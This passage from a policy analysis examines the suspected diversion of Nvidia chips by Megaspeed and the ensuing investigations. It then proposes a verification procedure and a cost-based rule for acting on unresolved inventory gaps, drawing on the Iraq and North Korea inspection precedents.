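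Huang testified that Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) dates the listing to June 2025, five months before Nvidia's public assurance. Unless Megaspeed opened the remaining boxes in between, Nvidia vouched for chips it had not been able to see. Huang's testimony is more credible than the assurance because it was against the company's interest. The GB300s still arrived in November despite the listing, either because other companies supplied them or because they had been ordered earlier.

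US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 they inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms on its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*), which is a much lower standard than proof.

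Governments in the region are more cautious. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, while the trade ministry was still investigating whether it had. Megaspeed says Singapore closed its investigation without acting against the company. Singapore's prime minister said a day after the blacklisting that the country was still investigating possible breaches of its laws, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

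### A procedure for ambiguous findings

These cases suggest an order of work for an inspector who finds a gap:

1. Ask for records that people made at the time for another purpose. For Megaspeed, these are the server makers' lists of serial numbers, delivery papers, insurance policies and electricity bills.
2. Widen access to the places where the explanations predict different things. If the chips are in storage, inspectors will find them in the warehouses. If Megaspeed resold them, the buyers should have them.
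3. Agree in advance what will count as resolved, and by when.
4. Report separately what inspectors have seen, what they have confirmed as gone, and what they can place in neither group.

The parties could treat Megaspeed's gap as closed if the company gave a location for at least 99% of the serial numbers and inspectors then switched on 300 randomly chosen GPUs and found them all genuine. If 1% of the listed chips were missing or fake, a sample of that size would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The law firm's inventory would help if it lists serial numbers that a government can check. If the firm, which Megaspeed is paying, only states that all the chips are present, that would add little to the statement Nvidia has already given.

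Without an agreed test for discrepancies, a suspicious government can always ask for one more document, and an owner has little reason to cooperate. In 1999 the Security Council told inspectors to draw up a list of Iraq's key remaining disarmament tasks. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, presented the list on 19 March 2003, and the invasion began within a day.

The last step matters because officials can change a number's meaning as they repeat it. "Iraq has not accounted for 1,000 tonnes" is a statement about records, but it can turn into "Iraq has 1,000 tonnes", which needs evidence from the bunkers, from witnesses or from use. Epoch AI avoids this mistake in its smuggling estimate, which allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips having reached China.

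### False alarms and missed violations

Governments often have to act before they can resolve a gap. A simple rule compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. If p is the chance that the violation is real, acting is worthwhile when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Here F is the harm done by acting against an innocent holder, and M is the harm that acting would prevent if the holder is guilty. Suppose M is 100. Another inspection might have an F of 1, so a suspicion of about 1% would justify it. A trade ban with an F of 25 would require a suspicion of 20%. A war with an F of 900 would require 90%, and the government would also have to believe that the war would remove the danger.

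The invasion of Iraq led to well over 100,000 deaths. Even a government that was 80% sure about the weapons could have chosen the much less harmful option of continuing inspections. Inspectors were already in the country with broad access, and each month of searching would have improved the estimate. In North Korea, the danger was doing too little, since the inspectors' suspicions were right and the country later built a nuclear arsenal. Yet the United States had good reason to negotiate a freeze on North Korea's plutonium plants in 1994 and leave the 1992 gap for later. The fuel just removed from the reactor contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, probably more than twice the amount in dispute.

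False alarms also change how holders behave. If regulators punish every company that reports 100 missing chips, companies will stop reporting them and their records will overstate what they hold. A rule that excuses small losses when owners report them promptly, but treats a refusal to open boxes for inspection as serious in itself, would give honest owners a reason to report losses.

For Megaspeed, Epoch AI puts the missing chips at about 111,000 H100e, roughly 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. A cluster that size could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training in 290 days, 11 times California's threshold for frontier models. Given that capacity, a well-founded suspicion is enough to justify requiring a licence for new chips, which is costly for a cloud company but reversible. The US government imposed that requirement 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed on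 its own account. In the meantime, the company imported the 17,544 GB300s, worth about 40,000 H100e if each matches a B200. A criminal conviction needs much stronger evidence, and prosecutors would have to show where particular chips went.
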